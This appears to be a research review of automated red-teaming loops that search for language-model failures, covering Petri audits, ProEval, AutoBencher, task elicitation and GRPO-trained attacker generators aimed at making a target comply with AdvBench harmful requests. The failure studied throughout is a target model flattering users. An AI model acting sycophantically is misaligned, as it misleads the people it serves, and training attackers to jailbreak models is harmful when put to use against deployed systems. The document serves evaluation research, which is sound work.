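This example uses invented numbers to show how one failure changes the model's predictions. The model initially expects a score of 0.2 on every prompt, where 1 means failure, with a variance of 0.16 and a noise term of 0.04. The target then fails by flattering a user who shares a poem. For a similar prompt about a song, with a kernel value of 0.128, the expected score rises to about $0.2+0.64\times0.8=0.71$ and the variance halves to about 0.08. For a prompt about a tax return, with a kernel value of 0.016, the expected score rises only to about 0.26 and the variance stays at about 0.16.

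When other models have already answered the same questions, ProEval computes its kernel from their results, so two questions that models tend to get right or wrong together get a high kernel value. This works because models share many of their weaknesses. On two question sets, Huang and colleagues found positive correlations between the results of every pair of models they compared. A newly written prompt has no past results, so the failure search compares embeddings instead. In a "tuned" version, a small network first adjusts the embeddings to fit other models' past results.

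The search then ranks prompts by

$$\alpha(x)=\mathbf 1\big[\mu_t(x)+\beta\sqrt{v_t(x)}\ge\lambda\big]\times v_t(x)$$

where $t$ counts the tests so far. The first factor is 1 if the prompt looks likely to reach the failure threshold $\lambda$ and 0 if it doesn't. Among the likely failures, the rule prefers the prompt whose outcome is least certain. The setting $\beta$ decides how much benefit of the doubt a prompt gets. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, only the song prompt qualifies in the example above. With $\beta=1$, the tax return qualifies too, since $0.26+0.40=0.66$, and it wins because its variance is higher. A tester who wants safer bets can make $\beta$ negative.

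The simplest version of the search picks prompts from an existing pool. A second version puts the pool's top-ranked prompts, three to five at a time, in the generator's prompt as examples and asks it to mimic their reasoning pattern in a new problem. The instructions describe the examples as problems that AI models failed on, but the pool is unlabelled and the target's failures are only predictions from the Gaussian process.

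A generator tends to copy the subject of its examples as well as their difficulty, so the third version chooses the subject separately. A topic-modelling program sorts the pool into topics, each described by a few keywords, and UCB1 picks one. The generator then has to apply the examples' reasoning pattern to that topic. After each test, this version updates both the Gaussian process and the topic's failure count.

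### What the ablations show

Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in runs of 100 tests, with Gemini 3 Pro as the generator. One task used yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the other used school maths problems. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The table gives the ablation results for the versions with ordinary embeddings, along with three baselines that don't use the Gaussian process. The diversity column combines the topic entropy and log-determinant of the failures.

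| How the generator gets its guidance | Yes/no: failure rate | Yes/no: diversity | Maths: failure rate | Maths: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Random topic | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Examples from the Gaussian process | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| Examples from the Gaussian process, topic from UCB1 | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

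The generator's task is the same whether its examples are random or come from the Gaussian process, so comparing the two gives the clearest measure of how much the examples matter. Examples from the Gaussian process nearly doubled the failure rate on yes/no questions and more than quadrupled it in maths. They also led to the first maths failure sooner, after three to eight tests on average, compared with 17 to 27 for the baselines that generate their own problems.

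The evidence for the topic step is weaker. The step lowered the failure rate on yes/no questions but raised it slightly in maths. With the tuned embeddings, the rates were 33.0% and 20.7% with or without it. It lowered the maths failure rate on each of four other target models. No version paired the Gaussian process's examples with a random topic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of UCB1's choices from the effect of assigning any topic. UCB1 spreads 100 tests so evenly that its choices may have mattered little.

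The gain in diversity is also hard to judge. The paper's scaling of the two parts limits the combined score to 0.75, and most versions were already close to that. Only the generator without guidance scored clearly lower, because its failures were more similar in meaning, though they were spread evenly over topics.

That generator nevertheless beat the full method on yes/no questions, by 30.3% to 26.0%. The gap may be partly luck. Huang and colleagues describe ten runs of 100 tests, but every failure rate in their table ends in .0, .3 or .7, as an average over three such runs would. Over 300 tests, chance could produce a gap of four points. The 30.3% is also out of line with other results. With no guidance, the same generator caused failures in the weaker Gemma 3 27B only 20.5% of the time, and five other generators had rates between 6.5% and 15.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5, the strongest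 of the five targets, the full method with tuned embeddings reached 18.9% on yes/no questions, against 5.1% with no guidance.

All these rates use the generator's own answers as the answer key. Four of the paper's authors solved 80 of the generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. On five of the eight questions it got wrong, the target gave the same wrong answer, so these were not counted as failures. On two others the target was wrong in a different way, and on one it gave the right answer for bad reasons. The team concludes that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one, but that conclusion is based on eight questions. Some of the problems are also unclear. One of the published maths failures asks how much fringe is left around four square panels in a rug, without giving the size of the panels.

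### Letting the generator propose the topics

ProEval chooses from topics already in its pool. The earlier *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) leaves the choice to the generator. It gives GPT-4 a broad subject such as history and asks for descriptions of possible test sets, like "important events in WWII". *AutoBencher* then writes a small test set for each description, runs one target model on it, and adds the description and the target's accuracy to a list. In the next round, GPT-4 sees the whole list and has to propose topics on which accuracy will be low. If the target scored 90% on the Second World War, 93% on the industrial revolution and 70% on the history of science, a sensible next topic would be closer to the history of science.

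The tester declares the goals in advance as numbers. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and novelty is high when the models rank differently from what earlier benchmarks would predict. The tool picks the description $c$ that maximises

$$J(c)=\text{novelty}(c)+\text{difficulty}(c)+10\times\text{separability}(c)$$

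among topics that matter enough, which for history and similar subjects means a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. Novelty and separability require running every model, so the tool only computes them at the end. During the search, the generator gets nothing but accuracy. A run has eight rounds of five descriptions, with 50 questions for each description, and costs about $15. To make the questions harder and the answers more reliable, the generator also gets Wikipedia articles that the target can't see.

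To measure the value of the feedback, Li and colleagues removed the list of past results and simply asked GPT-4 for important, difficult and diverse topics. The final selection by $J$ stayed the same. The difficulty of the chosen test sets, compared with human-written ones, was:

| Subject | Human-written | AutoBencher without past results | Full AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
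| Economy | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.475 |

A difficulty of 0.440 means even the best model got 44% of the questions wrong. When the generator had no past results, difficulty fell by about two fifths in history, a third in economics and more than two thirds in science, where the questions ended up easier than the human-written ones. Novelty also fell, but within the margins of error. The feedback clearly helped the generator find hard topics, which matches the team's earlier observation that GPT-4 on its own tends to suggest well-known ones.

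The feedback doesn't help the generator find many different hard topics, because $J$ has no term for variety and the tool returns only the best description. Li and colleagues list diversity and coverage among the goals that future versions could add. No rule makes the generator try new topics either, so GPT-4 decides how much to explore.

More recent work suggests that language models are bad at exploring. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models including GPT-5 did worse than simple methods with an explicit rule for exploration. The models settled on mediocre solutions too early and gained little from a larger budget. Splitting the budget into several independent attempts helped, as did periodically summarising the history.

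*Semantic Bandits* (2026) suggests that the names of the options influence which ones a model tries. In one set of tests, the UCB1 algorithm had tried all three options by the third turn. After ten turns, the language model OLMo 3.1 32B had tried an average of 1.0 to 2.9 options, depending on the scenario, the labels and the reward scale. Meaningless labels usually led to more exploration than meaningful ones. Topics in a test suite have meaningful names, so a generator that predicts "poems" will bring out flattery may never test "tax returns" enough.

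A loop can combine the generator's ability to invent topics with an explicit rule for exploring them. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) arranges past tests in two trees, one for broad exploration and one for close study. In the broad tree, the program groups past prompts by their embeddings, shows the generator a typical prompt from each group and asks for one on a topic different from all of them. In the other tree, the generator keeps the topic but changes details such as names. A version of UCB with an adjustable bonus picks a tree and then a test within it, based on how often the target has failed new tests written from each one. The balance between the trees therefore varies with the target and the subject. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, the broad tree accounted for 36% of the tests on academic exam questions and 76% on questions about common misconceptions.

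The ProbeLLM team also writes down what a loop should aim for:

$$U=\sum_{k}\min(n_k,m)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of failures of kind $k$, and $m$ is the most that can count from any one kind. With a cap of 5, the even suite from the previous section scores 50 and the lopsided one scores 14, although both contain 100 failures. The formula guides the design, but the program doesn't maximise it directly. ProbeLLM works only on questions with checkable answers, so it couldn't yet test for flattery.

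### Findings that are only luck

Choosing tests by their scores also creates a statistical problem. One failure in four tests can occur by chance on a topic with a true failure rate of 2%. If a loop tries many topics, follows up on those with bad early results, and counts those results as evidence, some of its findings will be false.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an agent that aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are wrong. Before it writes any prompts for a hypothesis, such as "the target flatters nervous users", it fixes the statistical test and the baseline, and it keeps both for every later round on that hypothesis. In one configuration, the part that picks the next hypothesis receives only coarse categories of results, never the target's answers or summaries of the failures. A separate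 model call with no earlier context writes the prompts.

This arrangement withholds the information that made AutoBencher's topics harder from the generator. That would be a big loss for a tester who mainly wants leads, but a tester who wants to publish a claim about the target needs some protection of this kind. Testers could instead run the loop freely and then retest its findings with fresh prompts.

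### Feedback inside one conversation

In the examples so far, each test ends before the next is chosen, but Anthropic's Petri makes choices within a conversation. Anthropic released Petri's third version in May 2026 and handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

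A Petri test starts from a seed, a short description of a scenario. The package has more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The generator, which Petri calls the auditor, plans the scenario, writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. After each of the target's replies, it decides what to send next, for up to 30 turns by default.

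The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that this resets the target's side of the conversation to that point, while the auditor keeps everything it saw on the abandoned branch. For example, if a user shares a poem and the target gives honest criticism, the auditor can return to the moment before the poem, have the user mention being nervous, and check whether the target still gives honest criticism. Because everything before that moment is identical, the comparison is better controlled than one between two separate conversations.

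The scorer, a judge model, plays no part in these decisions. It reads the transcript, with the branch points marked, only after the conversation ends. It then grades the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, justifying each grade in writing. Some dimensions grade the test itself, such as whether the auditor got stuck in a loop or the scenario was implausible. During the conversation, the auditor relies on its own reading of the replies, so it is prone to the early commitment that *Failing to Explore* found in language models.

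Rollback also gives the target more chances to fail. If a target flatters in 10% of its replies to a given message, five tries will catch it at least once 41% of the time. Petri can cache replies for reuse, but according to Meridian Labs it stores each branch's replies separately, so repeating a message in a new branch can produce a different answer. Repeated tries help find rare behaviour, but a high judge score after many rollbacks is weak evidence that the behaviour is common.

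*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) changes how a test chooses which conversation branches to continue. The system runs several conversations at once, tries more than one next message in each, and continues only the branches ranked highest by a learned value function. This small predictor uses the target's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, to estimate how high the judge's scores are likely to go if a branch continues. A branch can therefore rank high before the behaviour has appeared.

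They tested the system on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and 18 behaviours, including sycophancy. They measured the highest judge score in each audit, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the learned predictor with three alternatives: Petri with the same number of tokens, the same several-branch search with random choices, and the same search with a strong judge model ranking the branches during the search.

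Much of the gain came from keeping several branches. Even with random choices, this search beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the two larger ones. Ranking by the learned predictor added another 0.06 to 0.10. Ranking by the judge did about as well but needed 288 extra calls to Claude Opus 4.8 in every audit, while the predictor reuses numbers that the target computes anyway.

A well-behaved target gives the predictor few failures to learn from. Jao and Lampinen therefore trained it on audits of the smallest Gemma 3 model. That predictor worked as well on the two larger models as predictors trained on audits of those models. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choices.

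The method needs access to the target's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API. All the tests were on one family of models. The predictor also learns from a judge's scores, so it will steer the search towards whatever the judge wrongly marks as a failure. The highest score in an audit doesn't measure variety, so a search that finds the same kind of flattery in every audit would do as well as one that finds a new kind each time.

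## What do written rationales add to the scores?

The earlier prompt about a clumsy poem scored 9 out of 10 for flattery. If the generator gets only the prompt and the score, it can't determine whether the poem, the user's pride or the request for an opinion led to the high score, so its safest next step is to write another prompt about a poem.

Suppose the scorer adds a rationale that mentions how proud the user was. This gives the generator a possible cause to test on a different topic. It might write a user who is proud of doing their own tax return, which contains an obvious mistake. If the target praises the return, the loop has reached a new topic in one step. If the target points out the mistake, pride alone is probably not the cause.

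The rationale mainly explains the score. The scorer can explain why a reply counts as flattery, but it can only guess why the target wrote it. If the target writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning is more direct evidence of the cause. For example, a line about not wanting to discourage a nervous beginner would suggest a different cause from pride, and so a different next test.

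The general argument for written rationales is that they give a search direction. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a loop that improves a piece of text by comparing each new version with the best so far. A preference between two versions carries at most one bit of information, so a search with nothing else has to try changes more or less blindly. A written comment can identify what to change, for example that the legs in a drawing of a unicorn should connect to the body. On four prompt-writing tasks with a small model, the method beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only scores, by 3 to 21 points. GRPO also changes the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. The paper also gives a mathematical argument, but it relies on idealised assumptions and is offered only as motivation. Searching for failures also differs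 from improving a drawing, because it requires exploring many directions and a persuasive comment suggests only one.

### Task elicitation

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built a loop that uses the target model's reasoning. Each run starts from an existing test with known answers, such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The system stores each of the target's answers, whether it was right, and the reasoning behind it.

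The system then picks a question that the target got wrong and uses embeddings to find related ones, some answered correctly and some not. The generator reads this group, then writes a hypothesis about the target's weakness and a new question to test it. The correct answers help rule out explanations. If the target handled most of the questions about contracts, for example, contracts as such are not the problem. A judge model then rejects invalid questions, a program rejects ones too similar to earlier ones, and the target answers the rest.

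In one domain, forecasting, nobody knows the right answers yet, so the team checks whether the target's probabilities fit together. If $a$ is the probability the target gives to one event, $b$ the probability of a second event if the first happens, and $c$ the probability of both, then $ab$ should equal $c$. The score measures the gap:

$$v=\frac{|ab-c|}{\sqrt{D+\beta_{\min}}},\qquad D=ab\,[a(1-b)+b(1-a)]+c(1-c)$$

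where $\beta_{\min}$ is a small constant. Suppose the target gives 50% to the first event, 60% to the second if the first happens, and 50% to both. The last figure should be 30%, and the score is about 0.32, just above the team's threshold of 0.30. The loop starts with the target's ten least consistent answers to 100 questions. The generator proposes hypotheses with five questions each, gets the results, and tries again until 30 questions pass the threshold. It then writes 30 more that closely resemble them, so half of the final set of about 60 adds little variety.

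The last step turns the questions into descriptions of weaknesses, which the paper calls tasks. A language model proposes features that the questions and hypotheses share, and a clustering program merges duplicates. Another program then picks features one at a time, choosing whichever most helps a small language model predict the text of the whole collection. The tasks are ranked from most to least novel, using a measure borrowed from AutoBencher.

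Brown and colleagues applied this method to five models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in six domains: legal reasoning, forecasting, truthfulness, jailbreaking, harassment and judging politeness in four languages. They report hundreds of tasks, compared with eight from an earlier method. They found that o3-mini tended to accept false claims that the prompt repeated. Generating around 50 usable questions took roughly a million input tokens. A stronger generator also exposed worse failures. GPT-4o's average inconsistency was 0.62 on forecasting questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

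The team also had GPT-4o write questions after seeing randomly chosen examples, examples marked right or wrong, or marked examples with the target's reasoning. The reasoning consistently led to harder questions on legal tasks, but not on politeness or TruthfulQA. Legal questions take several steps, so the reasoning can show which step went wrong, whereas a politeness rating is closer to a single judgement. Flattery probably resembles politeness more than contract law, so a flattery loop might gain less from the target's reasoning than the legal results suggest.

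The human checks were limited. People checked that the 300 invented personal profiles used in the harassment tests were plausible, but a model judged whether the questions were valid. One of the paper's examples suggests that this was not enough. The generator wrote a merger clause that requires a company's statements to be true except for errors too small to do serious damage, but wrote in the answer key that the clause requires accuracy "without regard to any exceptions". A target that read the clause correctly would be marked wrong, which would support the hypothesis that it struggles with such clauses.

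### Reasons from people

In Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026), people supply the reasons. A user writes instructions for an assistant, such as a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions, and a model uses them to write borderline inputs. One input is a question about how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, which the chatbot refuses to answer because it mistakes it for a question about employment. The user marks the refusal as wrong and writes a short reason, or picks one of two that a model suggests. The reason might be that the chatbot should always answer questions about credit scores, even when a customer mentions a job search.

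The system then writes three similar questions that keep the suspected cause but change the context, and the user labels the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot mishandles all three, the reason looks sound. If not, the user can narrow the reason. The system suggests a new line for the chatbot's instructions, adds the cases to a growing test set, and reruns the whole set to catch anything the change has broken.

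Sixteen university students wrote content moderation rules for a campus forum and a restaurant review site, using this system and a plain editor for up to ten minutes each. They then labelled 20 real posts that they hadn't seen in either interface. The moderators they built with the full system agreed with their labels more closely than those built with the editor, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.69 against 0.56. Their test sets were also larger with the full system, averaging 14.2 cases against 7.9, and 52% of those cases exposed a failure, against 27% with the editor. At least one participant found the generated cases too similar. The editor had no generated cases or suggested revisions, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from writing reasons.

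A simulation by Lee and Kahng comes closer to an answer. They replaced the people with programs that applied fixed moderation rules. After one round, accuracy on held-out posts rose from 0.403 to 0.502 with the full process, but only to 0.428 without the reason and the similar cases. They removed those two steps together, so the reason's share of the gain is unknown. The simulated users also took their reasons straight from the rules that produced their labels, so every reason was correct. The result is therefore evidence for the value of correct reasons, and a judge model's reasons may be wrong.

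### Taking the reason away

Other researchers have run cleaner ablations, though in loops that improve programs or instructions. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the code that surrounds a language model and controls what it sees. In one comparison on text classification, the model proposing new harnesses could see earlier code and scores, and its proposals had a median accuracy of 34.6 and a best of 41.3. Adding summaries written by a language model barely changed the median, at 34.9, and lowered the best to 38.7. With the full records of each run, the median was 50.0 and the best 56.7. The summaries seem to have left out details that would have helped. For a test generator, this suggests passing on the target's whole reply, and its reasoning if available, along with the judge's paragraph.

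*Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) gives the strongest evidence for written feedback. Removing structured diagnostic feedback from a search for programs lowered performance by 11% to 31% on four problems, more than removing any other part, and left the generator little better than random. However, diagnostics on a program can record facts, such as which constraint it broke, while the cause of a flattering reply is much more open to interpretation.

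Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether the feedback has to be correct. In the method they studied, a model compares a target model's answers with the right ones, writes criticism, and uses it to revise the target's instructions. They tuned instructions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the right answers with wrong ones, so the criticism was based on false information. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles.

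The tests could have missed a small effect, especially in the more expensive versions, which had five trials each. Still, the team's explanation is plausible. They think the feedback mostly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding that the answer is unknown, and rarely uses anything specific to one question. Rationales in a flattery loop could work the same way, by nudging the generator towards emotional users whatever the scorer wrote about a particular reply. A tester could check this by attaching each rationale to the wrong test. If the generator still finds as many failures, and equally varied ones, then the scorer's comments on particular replies aren't helping it.

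### A judge's account of its own scoring

A judge model could also explain how it scores in general, so that another model can correct its instructions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether such explanations help. The judge rated responses on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings. The first rubric was deliberately poor. Its six criteria conflicted in pairs, and it described a helpful response even when the judge was supposed to rate something else.

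In each of five rounds, the judge rated ten responses and Claude Opus 4.6 revised the rubric. Opus received either the scores and examples, or the judge's explanation of its decisions along with a summary of its accuracy. The team then measured the final rubric's error on 75 new responses. For every judge without special training, including three Claude 4.5 models, the scores and examples worked better than the judge's explanation. The explanations described conflicts between criteria that had not affected the judge's ratings, so Opus fixed the wrong problem.

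Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models to predict their own behaviour. The judge's account became the better form of feedback for the best version of each model. But they chose that version from 13 because it showed the largest advantage for the account, and choosing this way tends to select lucky results. For one of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B, the account was also better on average across all 13 versions. The team calls the effects small and dependent on the setting.

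They print the test errors for one run with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of verbosity (lower is better):

| Judge | Opus sees scores and examples | Opus sees the judge's account |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Trained to predict its own outputs | 2.800 | 0.613 |

Training the judge lowered the error when the feedback was its written account, but the untrained judge with scores and examples still had the lowest error of the four combinations. With the trained judge, the written account did better than scores and examples, mostly because the error with scores and examples was so high.

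The same paper includes a small trial closer to test generation, in which an auditor model received the target's own account of what might make it misbehave. In one scenario, the account made no difference with an untrained target, and the failure the target predicted never happened. With a trained target, the judge's rating of concerning behaviour rose from 2 to 9. These results come from single conversations, so they show only that a target's account of itself can sometimes be a useful lead.

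### When the reason is wrong

A plausible but wrong reason can shape later prompts so that the results seem to confirm it. Suppose the scorer's rationale is that the target flatters nervous users, when in fact it flatters almost anyone who shares personal work. The generator then writes ten prompts in which nervous users share such work, and the target flatters seven of them. Each new rationale mentions the user's nerves because every prompt does. The original reason now appears to have seven more supporting cases, although no prompt tested whether the target flatters calm users too.

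An accurate scorer can still give bad reasons. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) compared two versions of an essay-scoring model. The version that wrote feedback before each score had an average agreement with the reference grades of 0.8043, where 1 is perfect, and the version that gave only the score had 0.8036. The feedback made almost no difference to accuracy, so good scores are weak evidence that the reasons given with them are right.

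A suggestion from the tester can also steer the search. Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked quantum computing and artificial general intelligence too closely in its forecasts, and did the same with genetic engineering and therapeutics. After the first round, their instructions to the generator recommended difficult topics and gave those three technologies as examples. The inconsistencies may be real, but because the instructions directed the search to those topics, finding them there doesn't show that the target is worse on those topics than on others. The procedure also keeps only the questions that the target got wrong, so a hypothesis that correctly predicted failure 18 times out of 20 and one that did so three times out of 20 could be described similarly.

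The remedy is to use the rationale to predict results before running the tests, and to include cases where it predicts no failure. Zeng and colleagues use this kind of check on models' statements about themselves. They ask the model for a prediction, run it, and subtract from its prediction score the score of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. Without that subtraction, a model whose answers rarely change could look self-aware by always predicting no change.

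The same calculation works for the flattery example. The tester writes 20 new prompts on varied topics, ten with a nervous user and ten with a confident one, and uses the reason to predict flattery only for the nervous users. If the target flatters seven nervous users and two confident ones, the predictions are correct on 15 of the 20 prompts, or 75%. Always predicting an honest reply would be correct on 11, or 55%, so the reason adds 20 percentage points. If the target instead flatters seven nervous users and six confident ones, the predictions based on the reason are correct on 11 prompts, while always predicting flattery would be correct on 13. The reason now gives worse predictions than a constant guess, even though the target flattered seven of the ten nervous users in both cases.

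Lee and Kahng's three similar cases keep the suspected cause and show whether the failure recurs, but they don't show whether it also occurs without the cause. Twenty prompts is also a small sample. If nerves made no difference, a gap at least as wide as seven against two would still appear about once in 30 tries, so chance findings are a risk with reasons as well as topics.

Asking the scorer for two possible reasons instead of one makes the check more informative. For the poem, the scorer might suggest the user's pride and the user's nerves. The generator could then write one prompt in which the user is proud but relaxed and another in which the user is nervous but thinks little of the poem. The two reasons predict opposite results on each prompt, so each result favours one of them.

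## Why do loops narrow onto easily found failures?

A feedback loop writes more prompts like the ones that made the target fail. This alone narrows the loop, because small differences in how often each kind of prompt makes the target fail compound from round to round, even when the scorer is accurate and the generator could write every kind of prompt.

### A model with two kinds of prompt

Suppose a generator that tests for flattery writes only two kinds of prompt, one about poems and one about tax returns. The target flatters the user in 40% of the tests on poems and 30% of the tests on tax returns. The loop picks its examples at random from the last round's successes, and the generator copies the kind of whatever example it gets. Each kind's share of a round is then proportional to its previous share times its success rate. If $p_t$ is the share of poem prompts in round $t$,

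$$p_{t+1}=\frac{0.4\,p_t}{0.4\,p_t+0.3\,(1-p_t)}$$

If 100 tests are split evenly between poems and tax returns, 20 succeed with poems and 15 with tax returns, so poems make up 20/35, or 57%, of the next round. Every round multiplies the ratio of poems to tax returns by 4/3. After ten rounds the ratio is $(4/3)^{10}\approx 17.8$ to 1, and poems make up about 95% of the tests.

This narrowing produces few extra failures. The target fails in 35% of the tests under an even split and in 39.5% after ten rounds. In a round of 100 tests, that is four or five more failures in total, while the failures on tax returns drop from 15 to one or two. The speed of the narrowing depends only on the ratio of the two success rates, so rates of 4% and 3% would lead to the same 95% share.

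A tester can limit the narrowing by keeping part of each round out of the loop. If a fifth of every round always splits evenly between the two kinds, the rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}=0.1+0.8\times\frac{0.4\,p_t}{0.4\,p_t+0.3\,(1-p_t)}$$

The share stops changing when $p^2-0.3p-0.3=0$, which gives $p\approx0.72$.

| Round | Share of poems, all prompts follow past successes | Share of poems, a fifth split evenly |
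|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 56% |
| 5 | 81% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 71% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 72% |

The same arithmetic appears in research on models that learn from their own output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed image generators that train on pictures people have picked from several candidates, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. With very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is its reward, and then rescales. This is the formula above with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the success rate. They proved that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs. If each round also includes a fixed share of reference data, the model stays within a bounded distance of its best fit to that data, though the average reward still rises.

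They also proved that outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so if a target flattered equally often on poems and tax returns, the loop's selection would not favour either. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that picking outputs with several reward functions can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable mix. In testing, the equivalent would be several scorers with different rubrics.

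### Three training runs

The two-kinds model assumes that the generator copies examples. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by changing the generator's weights so that prompts with high rewards become more likely. In June 2026, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that a generator trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, tended to settle on a narrow set of approaches. In November 2026, Tava tried to reproduce this.

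The generator was Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. The generator worked from 96 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that a model should refuse. For each one, it wrote 16 prompts meant to make the target comply. A classifier marked each answer as a success or failure for the generator, and this mark was the generator's only reward.

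GRPO compares each prompt with the other 15 for the same request. The weight of prompt $i$ in training is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 prompts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all of them succeed, or none, every weight is zero and the group teaches the generator nothing. After every two generator updates, Tava also trained the target to refuse prompts that had worked. Each run had 12 such rounds, or 24 generator updates.

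After each update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Attack diversity retention compares their spread with the spread before training:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the mean pairwise distance between the prompts for request $b$ after update $u$. A value of 1 means the generator has kept its original spread. Before training began, Tava decided to call a run narrower only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75, a loss of a quarter of the original spread, and the generator had become more successful.

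| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| After 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| After 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After 12 rounds, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests on which the first prompt succeeded, before and after 12 rounds | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. Success rose while diversity fell. Near-copies made up only 13% to 21% of the prompts at the last update, up from 0% to 4.5% before training, so exact repetition was not the main problem.

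Part of the fall comes from prompt length. Prompts roughly doubled in length in two runs, and even before training, longer prompts had embeddings that were closer together. Matching prompts by length raised the final figures by 0.07 to 0.09. The intervals for the matched figures were no longer entirely below 0.75, but they were all below 1, so some loss remained. Tava decided to stop at round 12 after seeing that all three runs had crossed the threshold, partly because of the budget. Stopping at that point makes the result look firmer than it is.

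The first and third runs lost almost the same amount of diversity by Tava's measure, but the first mostly settled on one approach while the third kept using several. A program sorted the successful prompts into seven families by general approach. At the last update, one family accounted for 79% of the successes in the first run. In the third run, that family accounted for 32%, and three others accounted for between 17% and 30% each.

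Diversity rose before it fell in two of the runs, reaching 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two in the second. The two-kinds model can produce a similar rise and fall if the generator starts far from what works best. If poems start at 10% of the tests instead of 50%, the two kinds become equally common after about eight rounds, so variety rises until then and falls afterwards. The real generator did start far from where it ended. Tava (2026) reanalysed the three runs in a follow-up published the same month, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, and found that the family that later led made up 7% to 8% of all prompts in the first three updates and 41% to 74% in the last three.

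A jump to 1.41 after a single update is too sudden for this explanation, though. The early figures are also noisy, with a standard deviation between the three runs of 0.30 over the first two updates, compared with 0.03 over the last four.

### Six possible causes

In a follow-up study of which part of the loop causes the narrowing, Tava trained three new generators for 24 updates each, all from the same random seed. The first run repeated the original set-up, the second kept the target frozen, and the third halved the generator's learning rate. Tava also re-examined the 72 updates from the earlier runs.

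| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the target leaves only a few prompts that work | Freeze the target | Diversity still fell, and sooner |
| Some prompts work better regardless of training | Compare prompts that resemble earlier successes with the rest | They succeeded 10 to 15 points more often |
| The reward reinforces whatever succeeds | Compare the spread of successful prompts with that of all prompts | Successes were closer together at all 72 earlier updates |
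| Each update uses at most 512 prompts, perhaps a skewed sample | Compare the sample with the full set | Almost the same mix |
| A few very large updates push the generator into a corner | Halve the learning rate | Retention still fell to 0.705 |
| The measure reacts to something other than variety | Adjust for length | Length explains part of the fall |

The clearest evidence that the target's adaptation did not cause the narrowing is that diversity also fell when the target was frozen. After 12 updates, diversity retention was 0.496 with the frozen target and 0.891 with the target that kept learning. By update 24 the two runs were almost level, at 0.519 and 0.552, so training the target seems only to have delayed the fall by about six updates.

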